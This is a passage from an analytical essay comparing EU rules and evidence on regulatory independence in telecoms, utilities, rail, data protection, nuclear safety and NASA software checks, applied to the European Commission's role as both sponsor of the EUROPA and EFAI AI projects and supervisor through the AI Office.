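EU law is based on the assumptions that a state tends to regulate a company too leniently when it owns shares in it, and that guaranteeing regulators' independence reduces this problem. Economists have tested both assumptions, most directly by studying the fees that new telephone companies paid to the old national operators.

In the late 1990s a new telephone company had few customers, so most of the calls they made went to people on the old operator's network. The old operator charged the new company a per-minute fee to deliver these calls. A change of a few per cent in this interconnection fee could decide whether the new company made a profit. EU law required the fee to reflect costs, and the national regulator had the final say. But experts disagreed about how to calculate the costs and what return on capital to allow,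 so a regulator could favour the old operator by choosing one defensible method over another.

Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, collected these fees for the 15 countries then in the EU from 1997 to 2003. Some Greek and Luxembourg figures were missing, which left 101 observations, each for one country in one year. The average fee for a local connection fell from 1.45 to 0.71 eurocents a minute between 1998 and 2003. Differences in fees between countries had little to do with population density, although density is one of the main influences on the cost of a network. They therefore looked at who owned the operator and how independent its regulator was.

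### Turning laws into a score

Edwards and Waverman compared regulators by giving each one up to a point for each of 12 features and adding up the points. Some features concern the regulator's leaders: whether a board or one person runs it, whether parliament helps to appoint them, and whether their terms are fixed and renewable. Others concern its money and staff, its powers over interconnection, whether it shares its work with a ministry, and whether it reports to parliament as well as the government. A regulator also earned a point for covering several industries and another for having operated for at least two years. Scores ranged from 1.5 for Austria in 1998 to 10.25 for Italy in 2003 and averaged about 6.5.

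Weighting the features equally is simple, but it makes two years of experience count as much as a fixed term. The list also omits the ban on government instructions and the limits on dismissal, two of the guarantees that led to the most litigation. Edwards and Waverman repeated their analysis 12 times, dropping a different feature each time, and found that the results did not depend on any single one. This makes the score more credible but gives a government little help in deciding which guarantees to adopt first.

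Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, scored 175 agencies worldwide. They treated independence as a quality that can't be observed directly, and used statistics to estimate how strongly each legal provision indicates it rather than fixing the weights in advance. Their scores had a correlation of 0.69 with an older index by the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi, so the two methods broadly agree but would rank many agencies differently.

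### When independence offsets ownership

Edwards and Waverman expected independence to matter more where the state owned more of the operator. They used an interaction model, which lets the effect of one factor depend on the level of another. Leaving out their adjustments for the year and the share of people living in towns, it looks like this:

fee = a + b × ownership + c × independence + d × (ownership × independence)

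Ownership runs from 0 for a private operator to 1 for a fully state-owned one, and independence is the regulator's score out of 12. b is the extra fee that goes with full state ownership when the regulator scores zero. c is the effect on fees of one more point of independence when the operator is fully private, and d is how much each extra point changes the effect of ownership. Without d, the estimated effect of independence on fees would be the same whoever owns the operator.

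In the version that Edwards and Waverman preferred, b was 2.618, d was −0.344, and c was too close to zero to matter. Now take two countries whose regulators both score 6.5, one with a fully state-owned operator and the other with a private one. The fee in the first country should be higher by b + d × 6.5, or 2.618 − 2.236, which is 0.382 eurocents a minute. That is more than a third of the average fee in the sample, 1.07 eurocents. Repeating the sum with other scores gives the following advantages over a private operator, in eurocents a minute:

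| Regulator's score | Operator half state-owned | Operator fully state-owned |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.54 | 1.07 |
| 5.5 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 6.5 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 7.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

One guarantee more than the average would thus remove nearly all of the state-owned operator's advantage. Above a score of about 7.6, the formula predicts lower fees for state-owned operators than for private ones. This is probably a side effect of fitting a straight line, since no country with a score that high had a majority state-owned operator in 2003.

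The size of the effect is less certain than it looks in the table. Edwards and Waverman suspected that something they had not measured, such as a country's legal traditions, might influence both its regulator's score and its fees. The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, which is related to the score but can affect fees only through it. They could not find one, so they sorted the scores into low, middle and high thirds and used those ranks as the instrument. But a rank made from the score will probably carry over most of the hidden differences it is supposed to remove. Without this correction, the advantage at the average score is 0.464 eurocents and each extra guarantee removes 0.199, so a little over two extra guarantees would cancel the advantage.

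An earlier study by Johannes Bauer, which Edwards and Waverman discuss, covered the same 15 countries but only the year 2000. It also found higher fees where the state owned more of the operator but, unlike theirs, found no sign that an independent regulator reduced them. Edwards and Waverman attribute the difference to his having only 15 observations, which is plausible. But their own 101 observations carry less information than that number suggests, because laws and shareholdings often stay the same from one year to the next. When they kept only 1997 and 2003, which left 28 observations, the estimates were similar in size but statistically weaker.

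The causes are hard to separate. In Austria, between 1998 and 2003, the regulator's score rose from 1.5 to 5, the state's share of the operator fell from 100% to 47%, and the fee fell by more than half. In Luxembourg, the state kept the whole company and the regulator gained only one point, but the fee still fell by more than 60%. EU pressure was pushing fees down everywhere, so the effects of ownership and independence have to be estimated from the variation in fees that this pressure doesn't explain.

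The finding that ownership raises fees is the better supported of the two, since Bauer also found it. The most useful result on independence may be that a higher score made no measurable difference for private operators. Guarantees of independence seem to have had an effect where the government had money at stake, as it would with a publicly built AI model.

### Debt and the regulator's fear of bankruptcy

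A regulator protected from ministers' interference can still come under pressure from the company it regulates. Regulators set prices high enough for a utility to cover its costs, and they do not want it to go bankrupt and interrupt the water supply. A company that borrows heavily may therefore be allowed to charge more. The English company Anglian Water raised its debt from 7% to 49% of its capital between 1997 and 2005.

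Bortolotti, Cambini and colleagues (2011), in *Capital Structure and Regulation*, looked for this behaviour in 92 listed utilities, including energy, water, telecoms and motorway companies, in the same 15 countries from 1994 to 2005. They measured debt as a share of debt plus the company's stock-market value. Among companies with an independent regulator, this share averaged 20.7% in privately controlled companies and 17.8% in state-controlled ones. Where a ministry or local government still regulated the company, the averages were 16.4% and 12.7%. After adjusting for size, profits and other differences, privately controlled companies with an independent regulator had debt about six percentage points higher than state-controlled ones, although the gap was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

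They then examined whether the debt or the higher prices came first, using a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one quantity help predict another. In privately controlled companies, higher debt predicted higher prices two years later, but higher prices did not predict debt. In state-controlled companies, neither predicted the other. The prices were industry averages for each country, not the companies' own, and a Granger test shows only the order of events. Still, the pattern fits the theory that private companies borrow to influence the regulator, while state-controlled companies don't need to because their owner can help them directly.

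Guarantees against political pressure would not remove this kind of leverage. A public AI laboratory could gain it by staking its whole budget on one launch, because its evaluator would then have to choose between giving a lenient verdict and forcing the laboratory to close.

### Investment under independent regulators

Utilities spend heavily on pipes and cables that they can't move elsewhere. Once these are in place, a government can win votes by forcing prices down, and a company that expects this will build less. An independent regulator should make a promise of fair prices more believable.

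Cambini and Rondi (2017), in *Independent Agencies, Political Interference and Firm Investment*, tested whether 80 listed European utilities invested more when they had an independent regulator, using data from 1994 to 2004. They measured each company's yearly investment as a share of the value of its equipment and buildings, which averaged about 11%. In their simplest comparisons, this rate rose by 2.3 to 5 percentage points when an independent regulator was introduced. After accounting for each company's earlier investment, the increase was 1.2 to 1.4 points across all companies and 2.4 to 3.3 points in the industries where countries had set up such regulators. They found no sign that investment had begun rising in the three years before a regulator was introduced, which makes it less likely that the increase was already under way.

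The effect also depended on who was in government. Cambini and Rondi placed each government on a scale from 0 for the extreme left to 10 for the extreme right. At the average position, 5.66, the benefit of an independent regulator shrank to about 0.5 points, and under strongly right-wing governments it disappeared or turned negative. They call this political interference and suggest that governments hostile to bureaucracy clashed with the regulators, and that these clashes made investors nervous. They had no data on phone calls, threats or overturned decisions. They observed that investment varied with a government's ideology, and interference is only one possible explanation.

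State ownership made no significant difference to investment, with or without an independent regulator. This need not contradict the telecoms result. A high interconnection fee moves money from the state's rivals to the state, so the state as owner has a reason to want one, whereas a new power line can benefit everyone. Effects on market value may be closer to the telecoms result. Cambini and Rondi cite Bortolotti, Cambini and Rondi (2013), who found that in countries with few constitutional checks on the government, politicians were more likely to influence regulators in favour of state-owned companies and so raise those companies' value.

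In his discussion of the study *Independent agencies, political interference, and firm investment*, Michiel Bijlsma, an economist at the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, objected that governments choose whether to set up an independent regulator and may do so to signal that they will leave companies alone. Investment might then rise because the government really does intend to leave companies alone, in which case it would have risen under a ministry too. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005), a comparison of 17 countries and seven sectors, considers another motive, which is that a government that fears losing the next election may want to put decisions out of its successor's reach. With either motive, countries that set up independent regulators probably already differed from those that didn't.

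Cambini and Rondi tried to solve this with instrumental variables, including the rule of law, government stability and the number of politicians who can block a decision. They detected no direct effect of these variables on investment in their data. Even so, the rule of law very likely matters to investors for reasons other than producing a better regulator.

Studies of broader outcomes have found less. Guidi (2015), in *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement*, reports no correlation between the independence of national competition agencies and either foreign investment or inflation. This is weak evidence against independence, because inflation depends on so many other things that a competition agency could do excellent work without affecting it. But it is a good reason not to promise large economic benefits from independence.

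### Why fees are easier to judge than safety tests

Fees and investment are convenient measures for researchers because anyone can look them up. A high interconnection fee clearly benefits the operator, and economists can compare it with costs or with fees abroad. Researchers have no such public figures for checking an evaluator's report that a model can't help a novice grow a virus.

None of these studies measured whether a regulator got its facts right. To measure that for safety tests, researchers would need to know the right answer independently, for instance by giving several evaluators the same model with a weakness planted in it. Konisky and Teodoro's data on pollution penalties come somewhat closer than data on utility prices, but somebody had already detected each violation. The telecoms evidence supports the narrower claim that officials with room for judgement tended to use it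 in the owner's favour. Evaluators have at least as much room for judgement, so it would be surprising if they did not share this tendency.

### Independent in law and in practice

Britain scored 5.75 on Edwards and Waverman's index in 2003, below the average, although most industry experts regarded its telecoms regulation as the most independent in the EU. Italy scored almost twice as high. Edwards and Waverman suspect that countries with weak traditions of independence write stronger laws than countries with strong traditions, in order to reassure investors. Across the 15 countries, scores on their index were lower where other indices rated the rule of law and control of corruption higher. A government can therefore raise its score by passing a law without changing how anyone behaves.

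Actual independence is harder to measure because successful pressure rarely leaves a record. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) used the appointment of agencies' chief executives in Western Europe as a proxy. They concluded that formal independence is an important influence on actual independence, but that the rule of law and the number of political actors able to block a change also matter. Cambini and Rondi read this research more pessimistically, describing the two kinds of independence as generally uncorrelated. Appointments are only a partial measure, because chief executives' party ties don't always predict whether they will give way to a minister.

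The most recent evidence comes from central banks, where governments have a similar conflict of interest because they owe large debts and gain from low interest rates. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, studied 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. To judge how independent each governor was from the government when appointed, they looked for past government jobs, party sympathies, friendships and family links. They also read the international press and surveyed economists in each country, 262 of whom replied.

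Many countries strengthened the legal independence of their central banks during this period, but the governors did not become more independent. Where a bank had gained the power to set monetary policy, reforms meant to protect its governor were associated with more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues compare this to a seesaw. A politician who can no longer give the governor orders has more reason to choose a governor who will do what the politician wants without being told.

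These appointments appear to have had consequences. A one-standard-deviation increase in a governor's independence, a typical difference between governors, was associated with inflation that was 0.46 percentage points lower and a chance of a government debt crisis that was 4.1 points lower. Ioannidou and colleagues caution that causation may run the other way, because governments may appoint allies when inflation and debts are already high. To address this, they looked at financial markets in the days around each announcement. Government bonds gained slightly more when the new governor was more independent, so investors at least thought the choice mattered.

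A government would be tempted to appoint an ally to an AI evaluator with a protected budget and a head whom nobody can dismiss. The central bank results suggest that outsiders can make this harder. The tendency towards political appointments was weaker in countries that were joining the EU or receiving support from the International Monetary Fund, where governments had to satisfy those institutions as well as their own voters.

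## Safety investigators and supervisors of state-run operations

The telecoms, postal and energy rules mostly protect competitors, who notice when they lose business and can complain. When a state runs a railway or keeps files on its citizens, a lenient supervisor harms passengers and citizens, who may never find out. EU law has other independence rules for the bodies that judge whether such operations are safe or lawful. These rules regulate a supervisor's daily work in more detail than most market rules do, covering who employs its staff, who writes its technical opinions and who may publish them.

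### Rail investigators inside the transport ministry

The European Union's *Directive on railway safety* (2016) requires every member state to have both a national safety authority, which certifies and inspects railway companies, and a body that investigates the causes of serious accidents. A cause may be something the safety authority approved or overlooked, so if one body did both jobs, it could end up investigating its own work.

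The *Annual Report 2019* of Poland's national investigation body (NIB Poland) sets out the independence that the directive requires. Investigators must be independent in organisation, legal structure and decision-making from the companies that run trains or manage track, and from "any party whose interests could conflict" with their work. A transport minister who controls a railway company is very likely such a party.

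Poland's transport minister was responsible for both the state-owned company PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe (PKP PLK), which manages most of the country's track, and the accident investigation commission, which worked inside the transport ministry. In October 2016, more than ten years after the deadline for applying the 2004 rail safety directive, the European Commission took Poland to the Court of Justice in Commission v Poland (C-530/16). It argued that neither the safety authority nor the investigators were independent enough of the railway companies. According to Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea's *Asunto C-530/16* (2017), the Spanish version of the official notice of the case, the European Commission said the investigators lacked a legal status that would guarantee their independence.

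Poland dealt with the safety authority quickly. An Act of November 2016 changed who supervised it in order to strengthen its independence, according to the *2016 Report on Railway Safety in Poland*. But the investigators stayed in the ministry, and in June 2018 the Court ruled that Poland had not ensured their independence. *Państwowa Komisja Badania Wypadków Kolejowych niewystarczająco niezależna*, an editorial by the legal scholar Biernat (2018) in a Polish law journal, called the investigators' commission "insufficiently independent".

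The State Commission on Rail Accident Investigation's *Annual Report for 2018* shows that little had changed by the end of that year. The commission described itself as fully independent of the railway companies, both organisationally and legally. But it carried out its tasks on the minister's behalf, and the minister decided its internal rules, its structure and the number of its permanent members. Ministry offices handled its personnel, finances and administration, and its email address belonged to the ministry.

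The investigators did criticise PKP PLK, the state's track company. After one accident, they told it to correct irregularities in the working conditions of level-crossing staff. While investigating an August 2017 accident at Smętowo station, they asked the company to remove a trackside sign because its own rules did not justify the sign's position, and the company did so. This is some evidence that the investigators were doing their job properly.

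The evidence is weaker for accidents that the investigators did not examine. The commission had to investigate serious accidents, but its president could choose whether to look into lesser ones. In 2018 it opened seven investigations, only one of them into an accident it did not class as serious. More than 700 companies had to report incidents to it, and with about a dozen people, it had to turn most cases down. A minister who controls the number of investigators can therefore influence how much they have time to investigate, without interfering with any report.

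The judgment left Poland to choose its own remedy. Poland could give another minister responsibility for PKP PLK, as Slovakia did with its telecoms shares, or move the investigators. It appears to have later moved the investigators, by attaching the commission to the interior minister. Moving a dozen investigators is much easier than moving a railway company, but the investigators still depend on a member of the same cabinet.

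Bulgaria and Lithuania had similar arrangements, and the European Commission also took both to court over the independence of their rail investigators. In Lithuania's case, it said the government's failure was preventing the transparent investigation of serious accidents.

Ireland's Marine Casualty Investigation Board, which investigates accidents at sea, included the transport department's most senior official, or that official's nominee, and the chief surveyor of the office that inspects ships. If a ship sank soon after passing an inspection, the chief surveyor would have helped to decide whether the inspection was at fault. The European Commission's *Maritime transport* release announced a case against Ireland over the board's membership, and the Court ruled against Ireland in July 2020.

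### Supervising the government's own files

Data protection authorities check whether companies and public bodies handle personal information lawfully. An authority may therefore rule against the government that chose its members. The EU's data protection directive of 1995 required these authorities to act "with complete independence". On 5 July 2005 the Commission sent letters of formal notice to Germany and Austria because it thought their authorities did not meet this requirement.

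In Germany, commissioners who answered only to parliament supervised public bodies, which could not normally give them instructions. Separate authorities in each German state supervised private companies and publicly owned enterprises that competed in the market. The state governments scrutinized these authorities, which in principle let the governments influence the authorities' decisions or cancel and replace them.

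The German government defended this as an internal check that the authorities were obeying the law. It argued that the directive required the authorities to be independent only of the companies they supervised. It added that the system had worked for almost 30 years and served as a model for other countries.

In *European Commission v Federal Republic of Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this defence because a government may have its own reasons to want lenient supervision of a company. The court took three examples from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. A government may be a partner in the project that uses the data, or have a contract with the company. It may want access to the company's database to collect taxes or catch criminals. It may want to protect a company that matters to the regional economy.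 Only the first example requires the government to have a stake in the project, so the telecoms rule on separating owners from regulators would not cover the other two.

The judges found a breach even though they accepted that the state governments were trying to uphold the law. The "mere risk" of political influence was enough, because the authorities might adjust their decisions in advance to avoid a clash with the government. The judges also cared how the authorities looked to the public, since people have to trust the bodies that protect their privacy.

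Germany also raised the democratic objection that it later made about its energy regulator. The judges agreed that it was "inconceivable" for parliament to have no influence over such authorities, but found that it did not need day-to-day control, because it could still define their powers and require them to report on their work.

### Whose staff are they?

The Austrian authority, the DSK, seemed better protected, but it depended on officials from one of the bodies it supervised, the Federal Chancellery, which was the head of government's department. The DSK's six members had five-year terms, and the law forbade anyone to give them instructions. But they were part-time and could hold other jobs, so they relied heavily on their staff, who were all Chancellery officials. In practice, the "managing member" who ran the DSK's daily business was a Chancellery official too.

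Austria argued that none of this mattered as long as nobody could tell the members what to decide. In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that freedom from instructions was essential but held that it was not enough, and found three faults in the arrangement.

The managing member still had a superior in the federal administration. The superior could not give orders about DSK cases, but assessed the managing member's performance and could encourage or hold back a promotion. An official could tell, without being ordered, which decisions would please the superior. Austria pointed out that the DSK's own internal rules, not the law, gave the job to a federal official. The judges answered that the state was responsible for passing laws that guaranteed independence.

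The staff had the same problem. Austria said they only carried out the members' decisions, but the judges thought that members with other jobs would depend on the staff for much of the work. The judges' view is realistic, because the person who prepares a file chooses which facts go on the first page and which questions to put to the department under investigation. If that person is employed by the department and will return to it after the case, a part-time member reading the file is unlikely to notice what is missing.

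The Chancellor also had a right to information from the DSK about all its work at any time. Austria described this as a link between an independent body and parliament. The judges objected that the right was unconditional. Even during an investigation into the Chancellery, the head of government could have asked what the DSK had found before it reached a decision.

The judges allowed a ministry to hold the budget of the DSK, Austria's data protection authority, provided that the way it supplied staff and equipment did not compromise the DSK's independence. Balthasar (2013), in *‘Complete Independence’ of National Data Protection Supervisory Authorities*, considered this judgment far more moderate than the one against Germany. It was still demanding for the Austrian government, which had to reorganise the whole office. The EDPS's press release *Commission v. Austria* (2012) emphasised the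 DSK's "close ties" with the Chancellery.

The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, went further than the Court on staff and budgets. Each authority must choose its own staff, who take direction only from the authority's members. It must also have a separate, public annual budget, although this may be part of the overall state budget.

The market rules also require regulators to have enough staff, but the Austrian case shows why enough staff does not guarantee independence. An authority with 50 excellent officials on loan from a ministry could be less independent than one with ten of its own. Borrowing staff is especially tempting in technical fields, where the department that runs the operation often employs most of the people who understand it. A government could easily staff an AI evaluator this way, with engineers who expect to return to the public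 laboratory that built the model.

### Nuclear testers and nuclear decision-makers

In nuclear power, the state may own the reactors, promote their construction and license them. Directive 2009/71/Euratom, the EU's nuclear safety law, requires a regulator that is functionally separate from any body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. After the Fukushima accident, the member states strengthened this requirement in a 2014 amendment.

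Under the amended Article 5, the regulator may not seek or take instructions from such bodies in its regulatory work. It must have its own appropriate budget, enough qualified staff, and procedures for preventing and resolving conflicts of interest, and it must base its decisions on robust and transparent safety requirements. It must also be able to give safety information to the public without clearance from any other body, unless doing so would endanger an overriding interest such as security.

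The clearance rule has no close equivalent in the market rules. A telecoms regulator's decision becomes public when the regulator applies it to a company, so a ministry can't easily hide it. But a safety finding may not lead to any formal decision, and a government that owns the reactor could delay publication by asking for another review. The rule removes the need for permission to publish, though the scope of its security exception is open to dispute.

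"Functionally separate" is a weaker phrase than the "effective structural separation" in telecoms law. Article 5 does not specify which minister, if any, may have authority over the regulator, or whether the experts who assess a reactor should work for the body that decides whether it may run. The regulator may use outside scientific and technical help but does not have to.

The French state owns all of EDF, which operates the country's nuclear power stations. Until the end of 2024, the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) made the regulatory decisions about them, while a separate institute, the IRSN, did research and provided most of the technical assessments. If EDF wanted to keep a reactor running with a worn component, for example, the IRSN's engineers would study the component and write an opinion, and the ASN would decide whether to allow it. A law of May 2024 merged the two bodies into the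 Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR) from January 2025.

Supporters of the merger wanted faster decisions while France was planning new reactors and extending the lives of old ones. With two bodies, specialists at one wrote opinions for specialists at the other, and both bodies competed for the same small group of engineers. In an emergency, a single authority would have all the knowledge in one place. A decision-maker can also ask better questions when the person who did the calculation works in the same organization. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had its own technical staff, so the combination is not unusual.

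Opponents feared that the public would no longer see where a decision departed from the experts' advice. Suppose the institute recommends replacing a component within a year and the authority gives EDF five years. If both documents are public, a journalist or a member of parliament can ask the authority to explain the difference, and there may be a good explanation. If the experts and the decision-makers work for the same managers, someone can ask the experts to reconsider the one-year limit before anyone outside sees it. The experts may also stop proposing limits that they expect their managers to reject. The Court had much the same worry about the Austrian official and his promotion.

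The old arrangement had a weakness, because several ministries supervised the IRSN, a public institute, while the ASN was an independent authority. The merger therefore brought the experts closer to the decision-makers but moved them further from ministers, whose government owned EDF. Which change matters more depends on where pressure is likely to come from. A government that wanted a reactor back in service before winter might have found it easier to pressure an institute it supervised than an independent authority.

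The 2024 law is meant to keep some of the old separation inside the new body. The ASNR's internal rules must distinguish between the staff who assess a case and the staff who prepare the decision, and must cover how the authority publishes expert findings. Both groups still answer to the same leadership, which can revise those rules more easily than parliament can change a law.

The ASNR has existed for less than two years, which is too short to judge how the merger has affected safety. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that even a much worse regulator might go decades without one. A more useful early test would be how often the ASNR publishes expert opinions that are stricter than its own decisions, and whether it publishes them before the decisions or alongside them. If such disagreements disappeared, the experts and decision-makers would probably be settling their differences in private,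 since they are unlikely to have started agreeing about everything.

A government can separate assessment from decision without giving assessors the final say. A regulator has to weigh matters that a materials engineer does not, such as the danger of a winter without enough electricity. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. They note that independent evaluators can currently "look and warn, but not stop".

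### NASA's checks on its own software

NASA builds many of its spacecraft itself or directs the contractors who do. Much of the expertise needed to check them is inside the agency, so NASA cannot leave the checking to a regulator that lacks it. It therefore requires independent verification and validation of the software for its most important projects. Verification means checking whether the program meets its specification, and validation means checking whether a program that met the specification would do what the mission needs. A dedicated group in Fairmont, West Virginia, does this work for projects across the agency.

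NASA's software assurance standard requires three kinds of independence:

- **Technical independence** means that the people who check the software took no part in developing it. They form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system is supposed to solve it.
- **Managerial independence** means that they work in a different organisation from the developers and the project's managers. They decide which parts of the software to examine, which methods to use and when to do the work. They can also report their findings without the developers' approval.
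- **Financial independence** means that someone outside the development organisation controls the money for the checks. The checkers do not have to control it themselves, but they need enough to finish, and nobody may use it to put pressure on them.

Technical independence protects against errors that developers can't see because they share an assumption. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one ground program produced figures in pound-force seconds and another treated them as newton-seconds, although each program's arithmetic was correct. A team that has worked with such figures for months may have stopped thinking about the units, whereas a newcomer who compares the program with its specification has to look them up. A newcomer can still make the same assumption, so technical independence makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

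Managerial independence guards against a project manager who knows where the weak code is and steers the checkers away from it. Without suppressing any findings, the manager could send them to a well-tested navigation module and leave the troublesome landing software until the week before launch, when it would be too late to act on a serious problem. Checkers who set their own programme can start with the landing software. They also need to be free to report without approval, because a developer who reviews a draft can dispute its wording until the launch has passed.

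Without financial independence, the checks could stop because the project ran short of money. Software projects often run late, and a manager who has overspent on development will look for savings in the remaining work, which tends to be testing. The manager may make this cut in the sincere belief that the software is fine. If the money for checking comes from outside the project, the manager cannot cut it, and checkers who find a costly fault do not have to worry that the project will hire someone else next time.

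These three requirements overlap with the guarantees for market regulators, but NASA applies them to a particular piece of work. An energy regulator can have a fixed-term head, a protected budget and freedom from instructions, and still base a decision on the grid company's calculations. NASA's rule concerns who did the analysis, who chose what to analyse and who could have cut it short. A reader can ask these questions about any single report without knowing the law that created the body behind it.

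NASA's checkers and builders belong to the same agency and have the same administrator, so they have only functional separation, which is modest by the standards of European telecoms law. The arrangement works best when a project team wants to hide its problems from the rest of NASA. It gives less protection when the agency's leadership is determined to launch, because the checkers only report what they find, and NASA's managers decide whether to accept the risk.

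## Governments that now build and evaluate AI models

The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models in August 2026, six weeks after choosing a company to build one on public supercomputers. It has had a few months to learn how to keep its evaluators independent of its developers, a problem NASA has worked on for decades. Britain, Spain and the United States also have government bodies that support AI development and others that evaluate it, though the public stake in the models varies.

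### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland are the founding states of the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The Élysée, the French president's office, presented it as their project "with the European Commission", and Paperjam's *IA* describes the Commission as accompanying it. It is unclear from either description whether the Commission will vote on the laboratory's decisions, contribute money or only lend political support.

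Private backers have pledged €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). The states will contribute supercomputer time, but Paperjam reports that they have not yet decided how much each will give. Telecompaper puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion, which presumably includes the value of some of this computing time.

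The only figure for the computing time comes from Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote and published without human review. It gives 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI models, which would keep about 11,400 chips running continuously. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, the time would be worth €200 million a year, compared with €160 million from the private backers. If the figure is right, the states would be the laboratory's largest supporters, even though most of the cash is private.

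The laboratory will be a non-profit, possibly a foundation, an association or a body under EU law. It will pay no dividends and have no share price, so an unfavourable evaluation would damage its founders' prestige but not directly cost them money.

The think tank CFG sees a safety advantage in a public-private non-profit, because it would face less pressure to "release or perish" than a commercial laboratory. CFG was writing about the European Frontier AI Initiative, a Commission programme with almost the same name, which aims to hand over its successful projects once "private capital can take over". Founders who expect to hand a model to investors have a financial reason to want a clean safety report, even if the laboratory makes no profit.

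The two initiatives may be closely related. The Commission announced the Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 and launched it in Berlin a month later, according to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reports that the Commission was planning a non-profit laboratory whose early priorities would include research on world models (AI models of how the physical world behaves). EFAI is also a non-profit laboratory that will study world models. If the two initiatives are the same project, the Commission helped design the laboratory as well as supporting it.

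The founders do not appear to have announced who will test the laboratory's models for dangerous abilities. They have set up an advisory committee that includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Such a committee can warn the laboratory about a risky project, but its job is to help the laboratory succeed, so it could not replace an independent evaluator.

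### EUROPA, the model the Commission chose

The Commission has gone further with EUROPA, a language model for all 24 official EU languages. In February 2026 it launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition for a European model with at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The winner would receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year. EuroHPC is a legal and funding entity through which the EU and participating countries pool resources for supercomputing (EuroHPC JU, 2026), and it has bought 12 supercomputers.

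In June the Commission chose a consortium led by Domyn (2026), a Milan company formerly called iGenius. The competition rules required a private company to lead the project, and the industrial participants had to be under EU control, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*. The Commission set the goal, picked the builder and helped provide the computers, but it does not own the builder.

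The European Commission has committed its reputation to the EUROPA model. In the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, who is also the commissioner responsible for the AI Office, said EUROPA would show that "we can match the best while staying true to our values". If the AI Office's evaluators found that EUROPA could help someone make a weapon, they would be contradicting a promise their own commissioner made before the model existed.

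The one-year limit on computing time also creates pressure to delay testing. If testers found a worrying ability halfway through training and wanted two months to examine it, the consortium would lose a sixth of its time on the machines unless EuroHPC extended the award. Domyn would have a reason to postpone the tests until training was over, and so would officials who wanted the project to finish on time.

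Postponing them would be especially risky because the consortium must publish the model's weights, its learned parameters. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. A lenient evaluation before release would therefore be hard to correct.

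Publication could also help safety, because outside researchers could test EUROPA without asking Domyn or the Commission. That would make a lenient official report easier to expose than one about a model that only its developer can run. But outside researchers would find a dangerous ability only after everyone had access to it.

The competition rules required "full alignment" with the AI Act, so a serious breach could also put the award at risk. The Commission would have to judge the breach as supervisor and deal with its consequences as sponsor.

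### The AI Office's two tasks

The AI Office supervises models and also runs much of the Commission's work on European frontier AI. In April 2026 it held the first meeting of an expert forum of AI developers, investors, industrial companies, researchers and member state representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

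The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) summarises the advice of more than 100 experts. They thought the most urgent priorities for the next two years were computing infrastructure and the energy to power it, and some wanted Europe to back a few risky projects with high potential returns. The report does not represent the Commission's official position, but the AI Office plans to rank the recommendations and "work with others to implement them". The Office published this plan 18 days before the Commission's power to fine model providers took effect.

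Combining the tasks has practical benefits. Few people in Europe understand how developers train frontier models, and officials who regularly meet developers learn what to look for in a test. The experts also said that frontier development is concentrated largely outside the EU. So for now, most of the models the AI Office supervises belong to companies in which the Commission has no stake.

Foreign developers have a different worry. The experts advised the EU to secure access to the best foreign models, and counted the EU's market size and "regulatory strength" among the assets that give it leverage. If the Commission were negotiating with an American company for access to its newest model while the AI Office was investigating that company, closing the investigation would be a valuable concession. There is no sign that the Commission has made such an offer, but a company under investigation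 could reasonably wonder whether the case was only about safety.

The AI Office is a separate unit of the Commission, which puts it second-lowest on the ladder of separation. The Court of Justice rejected a similar arrangement between two French directorates in 1993, but it was applying a telecoms directive, and the AI Act has no equivalent clause for the Commission. The French ministry was also in the telephone business, whereas the Commission is not selling EUROPA. The AI Office's arrangement falls short of the telecoms standard, but that does not make it unlawful.

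The EU Treaty bars members of the Commission from taking instructions from any government, so the seven states that sponsor EFAI alongside the Commission cannot order the AI Office to approve the laboratory's models. The Treaty offers no similar protection against the Commission's own interest in the result.

### Which models the AI Act requires anyone to test

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, which the EU amended in July 2026, the Commission must entrust its exclusive power over general-purpose models to the AI Office. The duty to test for dangerous abilities covers only models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Researchers often estimate the number like this:

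calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

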